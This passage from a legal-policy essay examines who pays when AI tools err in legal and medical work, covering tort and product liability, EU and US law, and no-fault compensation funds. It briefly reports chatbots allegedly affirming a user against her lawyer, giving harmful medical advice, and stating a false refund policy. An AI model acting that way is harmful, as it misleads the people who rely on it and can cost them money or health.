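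But the notary in *Biakanja* was preparing one will for one known beneficiary. A tool maker does not know who the clients are, and one faulty update could damage thousands of cases at once. Courts might also ask why the maker should owe the client a duty when the lawyer already does. The argument from *Biakanja* is fairly good against a company that sells law firms a product for analysing client files, but poor against the maker of a general chatbot.

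The rule has a sensible purpose, because a law firm and a tool maker can agree in advance who will pay for errors and set the price accordingly. But the client takes no part in that agreement and bears the loss if the lawyer can't pay.

### The lawyer's failure to check

Even if the tool maker owes the client a duty, the client has to prove that the tool's error caused the loss. As in a malpractice claim, this requires proving a case within a case. The maker would then argue that the lawyer's failure to check was a superseding cause, meaning an event that broke the chain of causation.

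Another person's carelessness does not usually break the chain of causation if the defendant should have expected it. Tool makers should expect lawyers to skip checks, because thousands of reported cases involve unchecked output and makers advertise the time their products save. A maker has a much better argument that the lawyer broke the chain when the lawyer learned about the problem and carried on. Steven Feldman ignored repeated warnings in *Flycatcher*, so a court could reasonably treat his later conduct as the real cause of the default judgment.

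If a jury blames both the maker and the lawyer, it will usually divide the responsibility by percentage. Suppose it assigns 20 per cent of a $100,000 loss to the maker and 80 per cent to an uninsured lawyer. In some states the client can collect only $20,000 from the maker, while in others the client can collect the full $100,000 and the maker can then try to recover the lawyer's share from the lawyer.

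A tool maker might also rely on a rule from medicine, under which a drug company normally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. That works for a known side effect, because the doctor can weigh it against a particular patient's needs. But a warning that software may make mistakes is too general for a lawyer to weigh in the same way.

### Is an AI tool's output a product?

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by its defective product, even if it was as careful as possible. The injured person has to prove the defect and the harm but not negligence, which could help someone who has no access to a tool maker's records. In many states, a person who blames the design must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Evidence like Demir's experiment, in which a second model's check roughly halved the rate of wrong citations, might help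 show this.

American courts disagree about whether software is a product, and the answer is least clear when the harm comes from what the software tells someone. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the book's contents were ideas. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

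Rodgers v. Christie (2020) is closer to a case of delegated AI error. New Jersey judges used a scoring tool to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation that developed the tool after a released man allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it supplied information and recommendations.

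A federal judge in Florida was more receptive in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with chatbots. The judge let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later settled.

Under that distinction, a lawyer's client would have a stronger complaint that the tool had no citation check than that a particular sentence was false. The chart is also a better comparison than the mushroom book, since lawyers use a research tool to get specific facts they can act on. But even if a court accepts this argument, the client will probably lose, because product liability generally covers injuries to people and damage to their property, so the financial-loss rule applies here as well.

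### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU has settled much of what is disputed about software in the United States. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024). The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), defines "product" to include software, even when customers use it over the internet. Someone harmed by a product built on another company's defective AI model can claim from both companies. If the directive covered a lawyer's error, the client could pursue both the company that sold the research tool and the developer of the model inside it.

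Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The preamble confirms that purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap in liability with JPMorgan Chase's October warning that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

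Suppose a homeowner in Germany loses a €100,000 claim against a builder because the lawyer's AI tool left out the best precedent. The homeowner can't recover the €100,000 under the directive, because none of the three categories covers it. If the defeat caused a medically recognised depression, the homeowner could try to claim for treatment and lost earnings. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a research tool that misses a precedent performs poorly but isn't obviously unsafe.

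Suppose that radiology software misses a tumour and the patient becomes seriously ill because treatment starts late. The illness is a personal injury. The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist also missed the tumour, and no disclaimer in its contract with the hospital limits the patient's claim. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can still try to rebut this, or prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

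The patient therefore avoids most of the obstacles that a lawyer's client faces in America, but one dispute remains over what counts as a product. Under the directive's preamble, AI systems are products but information is not. In a 2021 case under the old rules, a woman was hurt after following advice in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a chatbot that gives a doctor the wrong dose may argue that its answer is information too. That argument should be weaker for software that analyses a scan, because missing a tumour is a failure of the system itself.

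The 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market, though a substantial update can count as a new product. Germany's parliament voted for its version of the new rules in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Private parties normally cannot sue each other under a directive until the country has passed its own law, so an Austrian patient may have to rely on the old rules for now or seek damages from the state for the delay.

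### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. It would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presumed causation in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

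The proposed fault-based law could have helped clients recover financial losses in countries that already compensate them. But its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice to a person who then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that the harm could then be traced to a human act in the ordinary way. So a client whose lawyer read an AI summary and acted on it would probably have gained nothing from the law.

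*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari argued that the existing AI Act was enough. Such a law would help lawyers' clients only if it covered financial losses and advice that reaches them through a professional.

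### American statutes and bills

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule applies to both the tool maker and the lawyer. The statute does not create a new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation or blame someone else. A tool maker would have little need for the barred argument, because it could blame the lawyer.

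The proposed AI LEAD Act would go further by making AI systems products under federal law and letting injured people sue their developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the bill could remove the main obstacle to a claim over a lost lawsuit. The client would still have to prove a defect and show that the original case would have gone better without the error. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

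Federal politicians have also tried to restrict state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned the enforcement of many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal AB 316, and an attack on AI-specific statutes would not necessarily affect ordinary negligence law, which applies to every industry. Congress could go further and block claims against AI developers altogether.

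### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The plaintiff in the most prominent American lawsuit over AI legal advice is the ChatGPT user's opponent, the insurer Nippon, which is suing OpenAI after having to deal with her filings. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon over disability benefits and settled in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that she had given up that right. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Nippon alleges that she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT, which agreed that her lawyer had "gaslit" her. She dismissed her lawyers and allegedly used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, including one with a fabricated citation.

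Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 to recover its legal costs. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process and practising law without a licence. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a tool and can't have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool and that OpenAI itself had the necessary intent. No ruling on OpenAI's request has been publicly reported.

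Nippon's loss is purely financial, which may be why it did not sue for ordinary negligence. Claims for intentional wrongdoing can avoid the financial-loss rule, but they require proof of intent. A lawyer's client would struggle to make the same claims because no tool maker wants the client to lose. The claim of unlicensed practice is also weaker when a licensed lawyer reviews and signs the document. A bill in New York would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, but the client is not the user when the lawyer operates the tool.

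People who allege physical harm don't face the financial-loss rule. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California after her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Neither complaint, as Law360 describes it, involves a doctor who relied on ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't blame a careless professional.

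### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer recovered money from the business that had deployed a chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

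Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal held that customers do not have to check one part of the company's website against another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

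The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But its reasoning fits a client who receives false advice from a law firm's chatbot, or from a lawyer who copied it from a chatbot. The firm chose the tool, so it should not be able to blame the software. Moffatt also had a direct relationship with Air Canada, which is why a purely financial loss could be recovered. The decision is much less useful against the company that built the chatbot, which was not a party to the case.

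### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish would see a danger in always blaming the professional. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

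One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argued that focusing on those mistakes obscured automation's role. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and suddenly had to do so with confusing information.

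A lawyer who files an invented case, by contrast, has time to look the case up and a duty to do so. Calling Feldman a moral crumple zone would excuse errors that he could easily have avoided.

For some omissions, the professional may share the blame with others. Suppose a junior public defender has forty police reports to get through by Monday and uses a tool that summarizes them, which the office bought because nobody had time to read them all. If the summary leaves out an alibi witness, the defender deserves some of the blame, and so may the people who set the caseload and the company that sold the summary as a substitute for reading.

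Sanctions cases will rarely show how much blame the tool maker deserves. The judge has power over the lawyer who signed the brief and usually has no reason to investigate how the software works. So although a long list of punished lawyers is good evidence that lawyers fail to check the software's output, it is not evidence that the tools were reasonably safe to sell.

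## Would insurance or a no-fault fund compensate clients better?

Compulsory insurance would help clients who can prove malpractice but whose lawyers can't pay. A no-fault scheme, which pays for a defined kind of injury without proof that anyone was negligent, could compensate more clients. Its administrators would still have to decide whether the error caused the client a loss, which is usually the hardest part of a claim over a lost lawsuit. No country is known to run such a scheme for lawyers' clients, so the evidence comes from lawyers' insurance and from funds for other injuries.

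### Compulsory insurance in Oregon and England

Members of the Oregon State Bar insure one another through its Professional Liability Fund, which has been the compulsory provider of basic malpractice cover since July 1978, according to the bar's *Professional Liability Fund (PLF)*. The requirement applies to lawyers in private practice whose main office is in Oregon, and the basic charge in 2025 was $3,500 per lawyer, according to the fund's *Assessments & Exemptions* page.

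Its *Coverage Plan* limits cover to $300,000 per claim and $300,000 per lawyer per year, with no deductible. Defence costs above a separate $75,000 allowance count towards that limit, so a long defence can leave less for the client. Cover continues free of charge after a lawyer leaves practice, which matters because a client may take years to discover something an AI left out.

The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *2023 Annual Report* shows that compulsory insurance doesn't make claims easy to win. Between 2019 and 2023 the fund closed 3,645 files and paid a claimant in 1,054 of them, or 29 per cent. About 690 of the files involved no claim, only a lawyer who needed representation for a subpoena or deposition. Without those, the share rises to about 36 per cent, close to the 33 per cent that insurers paid in Missouri. Oregon clients have to prove the same things as clients elsewhere,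 but if they succeed against a lawyer in private practice, that lawyer will have some cover.

The process is also expensive. In 2023 the fund spent an average of $22,956 per closed claim, including $10,313 on expenses such as defence lawyers.

The fund's repairs may help clients more than its payments do. When a lawyer reports a mistake early enough, the fund can pay another lawyer to try to fix it. It attempted 379 repairs from 2019 to 2023 and succeeded in 337, at an average cost of $13,197. It chooses cases that look fixable, so its success rate would be much lower if it tried to repair every error. But a brief with invented citations is a good candidate for repair while the case is still open. If Steven Feldman had reported his first brief to a fund like this when another lawyer complained about it, a competent lawyer could have written the replacement, and Affable Avenue might have avoided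 the default judgment.

In England and Wales, law firms buy cover from commercial insurers on minimum terms set by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Lockton's *Law firms*, a broker's guide, gives the minimum limit as £2 million for any one claim, or £3 million for certain types of firm. The terms in SRA (2013) require insurers to cover both civil liability arising from private legal practice and defence costs. Unlike in Oregon, those costs normally don't reduce the money available to the client.

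English insurers may exclude only the matters listed in the minimum terms, as a later amendment by the SRA confirms. They can exclude some losses from cyberattacks and computer failures, but not a firm's liability to its clients. An English firm's compulsory cover therefore could not include the broad AI exclusions now appearing in some American policies. Even if the firm lied on its application, the insurer must pay the client and then try to recover the money from whoever was dishonest.

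An English client is also better placed than an American one because English courts can award damages for a lost chance. For the client whose chance of winning fell from 45 to 15 per cent, an English firm's insurer should have to pay about 30 per cent of the claim's value. An Oregon lawyer would be insured too, but the client would probably recover nothing.

Workers injured on the job in Oregon can claim from the insurer SAIF without proving that their employer was careless. SAIF accepted 83 per cent of the claims it processed in 2025 and took 35.3 days on average to decide, according to its *2025 annual report*. A fund for lawyers' clients is unlikely to match these figures, because it is much easier to confirm that someone broke a wrist at work than that a better brief would have won a lawsuit.

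### Patients in New Zealand and Denmark

New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974. In return, injured people gave up the right to sue for ordinary damages. The Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body financed by levies and taxes, pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces 80 per cent of lost earnings up to a cap. A patient has to show that treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. Until 2005 most patients had to show either a medical error or a rare and severe complication. In the late 2010s the corporation accepted roughly six in ten treatment injury claims. A complicated claim can take up to nine months to decide.

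The statute covers failures of equipment used in treatment and failures to diagnose, so a patient whose cancer spreads because software missed a tumour may have a claim. But claims about omissions still depend partly on fault. In Accident Compensation Corporation v Adlam (2017), which concerned a child injured at birth, the Court of Appeal held that a "failure" to treat means falling short of what an objective standard required. The patient may therefore get nothing if a careful radiologist would also have missed the tumour.

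The New Zealand statute also provides that a treatment's failure to achieve the desired result is not in itself an injury caused by treatment. A fund for lawyers' clients would need a similar rule, since every lawsuit that reaches judgment leaves at least one party without the result it wanted.

Denmark has run a no-fault scheme for hospital patients since 1992. Public authorities pay for most of it, and a national body decides the claims. Patients can receive compensation without proof of fault if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury. This is a higher standard than ordinary competence. The scheme also covers equipment failures and some complications that are more severe than a patient should have to endure. It accepts about a third of claims, and most decisions take months.

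The specialist rule would suit many AI omissions. In the earlier example of the forty police reports, reviewers could ask whether an excellent defence lawyer would have found the neighbour, without deciding whether the actual lawyer acted reasonably in trusting the summary. They would still have to estimate how much the neighbour's testimony would have helped.

### The American vaccine program

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. The program was meant to protect both injured children and the vaccine supply. It is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents. Someone who suffers a listed injury within a set time after a listed vaccine doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can try to show another cause. Anyone with a different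 injury has to prove causation.

By 2025 the U.S. vaccine injury compensation program had paid more than $5 billion and compensated a little under half of the people whose petitions it had decided. It rejected thousands of claims that vaccines caused autism after hearing test cases. The program also pays the lawyers of people who lose, if they had a reasonable basis for claiming. A similar rule would help clients with modest losses, whom malpractice lawyers often turn away.

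The program has been slow, however. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Most disputes are about causation, which claimants must still prove unless their injury is listed. Congress also capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and didn't link the cap to inflation. It would now have to be more than $700,000 to have the same value.

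The vaccine fund's legal protection for manufacturers shows a risk of creating a similar fund for AI. In Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs. Regulators review vaccines before manufacturers can sell them, but no American regulator has to approve a legal research tool. A fund that shielded tool makers from lawsuits would therefore remove one of the few outside pressures on them.

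### People cleared of crimes

Many American states pay people who were wrongly convicted, without requiring proof that a lawyer, police officer or prosecutor was negligent. The amounts vary widely. Texas pays $80,000 for each year in prison, plus an annuity. The federal government pays people wrongly convicted in federal court up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or $100,000 for each year on death row. Wisconsin's statute has long provided $5,000 a year, up to a total of $25,000 unless the legislature approves more. About a dozen states have no such statute.

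Suppose the man in the burglary example spends six years in prison because his lawyer relied on a summary that left out the neighbour. Texas would pay him $480,000 and Wisconsin $25,000 if he qualified, but nearly every compensation statute requires some proof or official recognition of innocence. He can win a new trial without proving his innocence, but if the prosecution then drops the charges because witnesses have died, he may never be able to prove it. Some states also exclude people who pleaded guilty, even if a lawyer's bad advice led to the plea.

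The National Registry of Exonerations reported in 2021 that more than half of the people on its list, all of them officially cleared, had received no compensation through either a statute or a lawsuit. A state-funded scheme may leave most injured people unpaid if its conditions are strict.

### The Post Office Horizon schemes

Two large schemes compensate people for errors made by computer systems, though neither system was generative AI. One involves Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu that the British Post Office installed in its branches in 1999 and 2000, according to Computer Weekly. Horizon wrongly showed money missing from branches. The Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran them repay the supposed shortfalls, and prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting.

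A subpostmaster who lost money in 2000 had to wait two decades to apply to the main compensation scheme, which opened in May 2020 (UK government, *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026). Some subpostmasters had already sued as a group and settled in 2019, but lawyers and litigation funders took much of the settlement, according to Hyde's *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026). Hyde also criticises the official claims process as slow and adversarial.

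Payments have been much faster recently. Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87 per cent of claims had been settled. The UK government paid over £1.5 billion after the summer of 2024, more than six times everything paid before then, according to its *Post Office GLO Scheme to close following successful delivery*.

Fixed payments probably explain much of the increase. Under the main scheme, a claimant can accept £75,000 instead of having every loss assessed, and more than 9,300 people had done so by the end of July, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). People with quashed convictions can accept a fixed £600,000. In the convictions scheme, 94 per cent of claimants received a first offer within 40 working days of submitting a full claim.

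The Post Office also paid about £120 million to top up earlier settlements. Many early claimants had therefore accepted less after an individual assessment than later claimants could get by taking a fixed payment instead.

### The Robodebt settlements

Australia's Robodebt scheme accused welfare recipients of owing money based on a calculation that spread their annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The averaged figure was A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference received a debt notice.

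Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under its Robodebt scheme and collected A$751 million, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement. The government agreed in 2020 to refund what it had collected, and a first settlement added A$112 million. A royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

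People whose money the government took can choose a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence of further harm. Those who had a false debt but did not pay it, and some whose debts were later recalculated, can get A$1,000 if they show a loss. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, and the resulting payment can include up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Some people get nothing because they answered the first letter with their own income records, which the department used to calculate the debt.

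Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered. If the administrator pays out all the compensation left after the A$35 million commission for the company that financed the lawsuit, they will receive about A$3,500 each on average. The Department of Social Services expected payments to begin before the end of 2026, according to its *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Beach's judgment gives February 2027 as the estimated date for finishing the fixed payments and July 2028 for the individual ones. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 could therefore wait 13 years for compensation.

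The first Robodebt settlement shows the risk of compensating people before anyone has seen the institution's records. A fund that quickly compensates clients for AI errors should let them reopen a settlement if the lawyer or tool maker hid evidence.

The Post Office and the Australian government also had records that could identify many of the people affected, which a fund for lawyers' clients would lack. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes how the agency sent notices to eligible people by post, email, text message or online inbox. Nobody has a list of clients whose lawyers missed something because of an AI summary. A tool maker that discovered a faulty update could tell the law firms that used it, and the firms could tell their clients, but there would be no similar way to find a client affected by a single bad summary.

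### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the claimant must show | Who pays | Amount | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon lawyers' fund | Negligence and loss | Lawyers | Up to $300,000, less some defence costs | Varies | About 36% of actual claims paid |
| English lawyers' insurance | Negligence and loss, including a lost chance | Law firms | Cover of at least £2m or £3m per claim | Varies | No comparable figure |
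| New Zealand patients | Unexpected injury from treatment | Levies and taxes | 80% of lost earnings, up to a cap, plus care | Up to nine months for a decision | About 60% accepted |
| Danish patients | Avoidable or unusually severe injury | Mostly public authorities | Ordinary damages | Usually months | About a third accepted |
| US vaccine program | Listed injury, or proof of causation | Tax on vaccines | Up to $250,000 for pain, plus other losses | Often years | Just under half compensated |
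| US wrongful-conviction laws | Usually innocence | Taxpayers | From $5,000 to $80,000 or more per year | Varies | Over half of exonerated people had received nothing by 2021 |
| Horizon | Loss or conviction linked to Horizon | Taxpayers so far | £75,000 or £600,000 fixed, or assessed loss | Two decades for many | 87% of claims settled |
| Robodebt | Debt based on averaged income | Taxpayers | A$1,000 or A$1,750 fixed, or assessed loss | Up to 13 years | Payments unfinished |

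The schemes can't be ranked by their acceptance rates, because they attract different claims. A fund known to be generous may receive more weak claims and so reject more.

### Proposals for AI funds

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, modelled on car insurance. Manufacturers or owners would buy the cover, and a fund would compensate people for damage that no policy covered. Manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund might have their liability limited in return.

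The Parliament had changed its mind about part of this by October 2020, when it adopted a draft law prepared by the German conservative Axel Voss. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems liable without fault and required them to carry insurance. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that caused financial loss. But the Parliament rejected a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in insurance. The Commission never proposed this version, which probably would not have treated a legal research tool as high-risk anyway.

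Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, proposed "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the guarantee funds in financial regulation that protect customers if a bank or insurer fails. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money. The schemes would pay for harm that is extremely hard or impossible to recover for through the courts, especially harm that nobody could have foreseen. Every lawyer should now expect AI to invent citations, so the fund would have to cover foreseeable losses too if it were to help clients whose lawyers can't pay.

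Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) that AI strengthens the case for compensating patients through no-fault schemes like New Zealand's. When a doctor and an AI system reach a decision together, a patient may find it very hard to prove who was at fault or what caused the injury. The argument is good when the AI is opaque diagnostic software, but weaker when a lawyer files a brief without reading the cases it cites, because the fault is then obvious and the client struggles instead to prove the loss.

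### Would professionals take less care?

Someone who doesn't pay for a mistake has less reason to avoid it. A flat charge like Oregon's basic one makes this worse, because a careful lawyer pays the same as a careless one. Deterrence was also the main benefit claimed for sanctions, and a client would gain little from a fund that led to many more errors.

Premiums tied to claims history would restore some of the incentive. Suppose a $30,000 payment to a client raises the lawyer's premium by $1,500 a year for five years. The lawyer then bears $7,500, a quarter of the loss, and the client still receives the full $30,000. English insurers already take a firm's record into account, and a firm that can't find cover has to stop practising within about three months. Insurers can therefore close a dangerous firm by refusing to cover it, which most fines don't do.

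But higher premiums could encourage lawyers to hide mistakes, and Oregon's repairs work only if lawyers report problems early. An insurer could waive the increase for lawyers who report an AI error at once and tell the client, and charge it to those who wait until they are caught.

A fund can also pay the client first and then pursue whoever was at fault. Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 takes this approach to self-driving cars. The car's insurer compensates the injured person and can then claim from the manufacturer if the software caused the accident. A similar scheme for lawyers' clients would leave the dispute over who was at fault for an unchecked tool to two organisations with their own lawyers.

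The Horizon case shows how such a right can disappoint. Tax Policy Associates' *Do Post Office failures stop it from suing Fujitsu?* (2024), which drew on conversations with litigation lawyers, reported that the Post Office's own failures left it little prospect of recovering the money in court. Fujitsu accepts that it should contribute, but MPs pressed one of its executives over having set aside nothing for this in its accounts, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee demanded an immediate interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). In July the government was still negotiating and waiting for the inquiry's second report, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* (2026).

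A fund that had no part in the error would be in a stronger position than the Post Office. But the tool maker could still argue that the lawyer should have checked, and the financial-loss rule might block the fund's claim as easily as it blocks a client's. Legislators would have to give the fund its own right to recover money from tool makers, or charge them a levy in advance. A levy based on each product's record of errors would also give makers a reason to improve their products.

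### Which losses should a fund cover?

A fund only for AI errors would have to find out whether AI caused the mistake. That could be hard, because the lawyer may have deleted the conversation or may not remember whether a case came from a chatbot or an old brief. The fund would also treat similar clients differently. If one lawyer misses a neighbour mentioned in the reports because an AI summary left him out, and another makes the same mistake after skimming the reports, only the first lawyer's client could claim.

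The simplest answer is to cover all of a professional's errors, as lawyers' insurance and the patient schemes do. AI use would then affect premiums but not whether a client gets paid. This would cost more than covering only AI errors, though compulsory malpractice insurance already covers most professional errors.

Telling an error from an ordinary lost case is harder. Like the vaccine program, a fund could keep a list of events for which it presumes harm, such as a court dismissing an appeal or entering a default judgment because of a lawyer's filing. Affable Avenue would qualify, though the fund could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its defence was hopeless. For other errors, a panel of experienced lawyers could estimate how far the error reduced the client's chance of winning, and the fund could pay that share of the claim's value. The estimates would be rough, but paying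 30% of the claim's value for a 30-point drop is closer to the client's loss than the zero that most American courts would award.

The list would not help a client who lost because an argument was missing and nobody noticed. That client would have to discover the omission and then persuade the panel.

### Cost and low payments

The cost depends mostly on how often errors cause losses, which nobody has measured. If one lawyer in a hundred caused a $30,000 loss each year, compensation would cost $300 per lawyer. If 45 per cent of the total went on expenses, as in Oregon's average closed claim in 2023, the charge would be about $545. If administration took the share allowed in the Robodebt settlement, it would be about $340. Both charges are small compared with a $3,500 premium, but they would rise quickly if the fund paid for omissions that clients currently never discover.

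Legislators can control the cost by capping payments, but some clients will then get far less than they lost. A$1,750 may be reasonable for someone who repaid a small false debt and got it back, but not for someone who lost a home. Letting clients choose between a fixed payment and a full assessment, as the Horizon and Robodebt schemes do, protects people with large losses and spares others the paperwork. The choice is fair only if clients get independent advice first, because someone who needs rent money next week may accept $5,000 for a claim worth $50,000.

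## Who should bear the loss, judged on the same four cases?

A client who had no chance to prevent an AI error should rarely have to bear the loss. Deciding who should bear it instead is harder, because the person who made the mistake often can't repair it. In four invented cases under American law, the answer depends heavily on when someone finds the error and whether money can replace what the client lost.

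### The four cases

In Case A, a prisoner appeals his sentence. His court-appointed lawyer files an AI-drafted brief containing three false quotations, and the judges notice them before ruling.

In Case B, a public defender reads an AI summary of the police reports instead of the reports themselves. The summary leaves out a neighbour who saw the defendant at home during the burglary. A new lawyer finds the neighbour seven years after the conviction. We assume that the neighbour's testimony would have given the defendant a 40 per cent chance of acquittal, and that he had almost none without it.

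In Case C, a supplier sues a furniture shop with six employees for $200,000. The shop's lawyer keeps filing fabricated citations despite warnings, which the shop never hears about, and the judge enters a default judgment for the full amount. With a competent lawyer, the shop would have had a 40 per cent chance of owing nothing.

In Case D, an Afghan woman asks for asylum in the United States. Her lawyer runs her Pashto statement through an AI translation tool, which turns "I" into "we". At the hearing she says she was alone when armed men stopped her. The judge decides she has changed her story and orders her deportation. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on a real Afghan refugee who lost an asylum claim after an automated translation made the same mistake.

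The last row of the table describes an imaginary fund that pays for a lost chance without proof of negligence and decides claims within about a year. It values each year in prison at $50,000, the federal rate for wrongful convictions.

| Response | A: false quotations | B: missed alibi witness | C: $200,000 default | D: wrong translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court repair | New lawyer and brief, from the appeals court, within weeks | Possibly a new trial, from a state court, after a year or more | Perhaps a chance to defend the claim, from the trial court, within months | Possibly a new hearing, from the immigration courts, if she asks within 90 days |
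| Sanctions | No money | No money | No money; the lawyer pays the court or the opponent | No money, or rarely a refund of fees from the lawyer |
| Malpractice claim | Little or nothing while the appeal is open | Nothing at a 40% chance | Nothing at a 40% chance; up to $200,000 from the lawyer or insurer above 50%, after years | At most fees and other financial losses, from the lawyer, after years |
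| Tool-maker liability | Nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| No-fault fund | At most a small sum for the delay | About $140,000, within a year | About $80,000, within a year | A modest sum, perhaps after deportation |

### Timing, and losses that money can't replace

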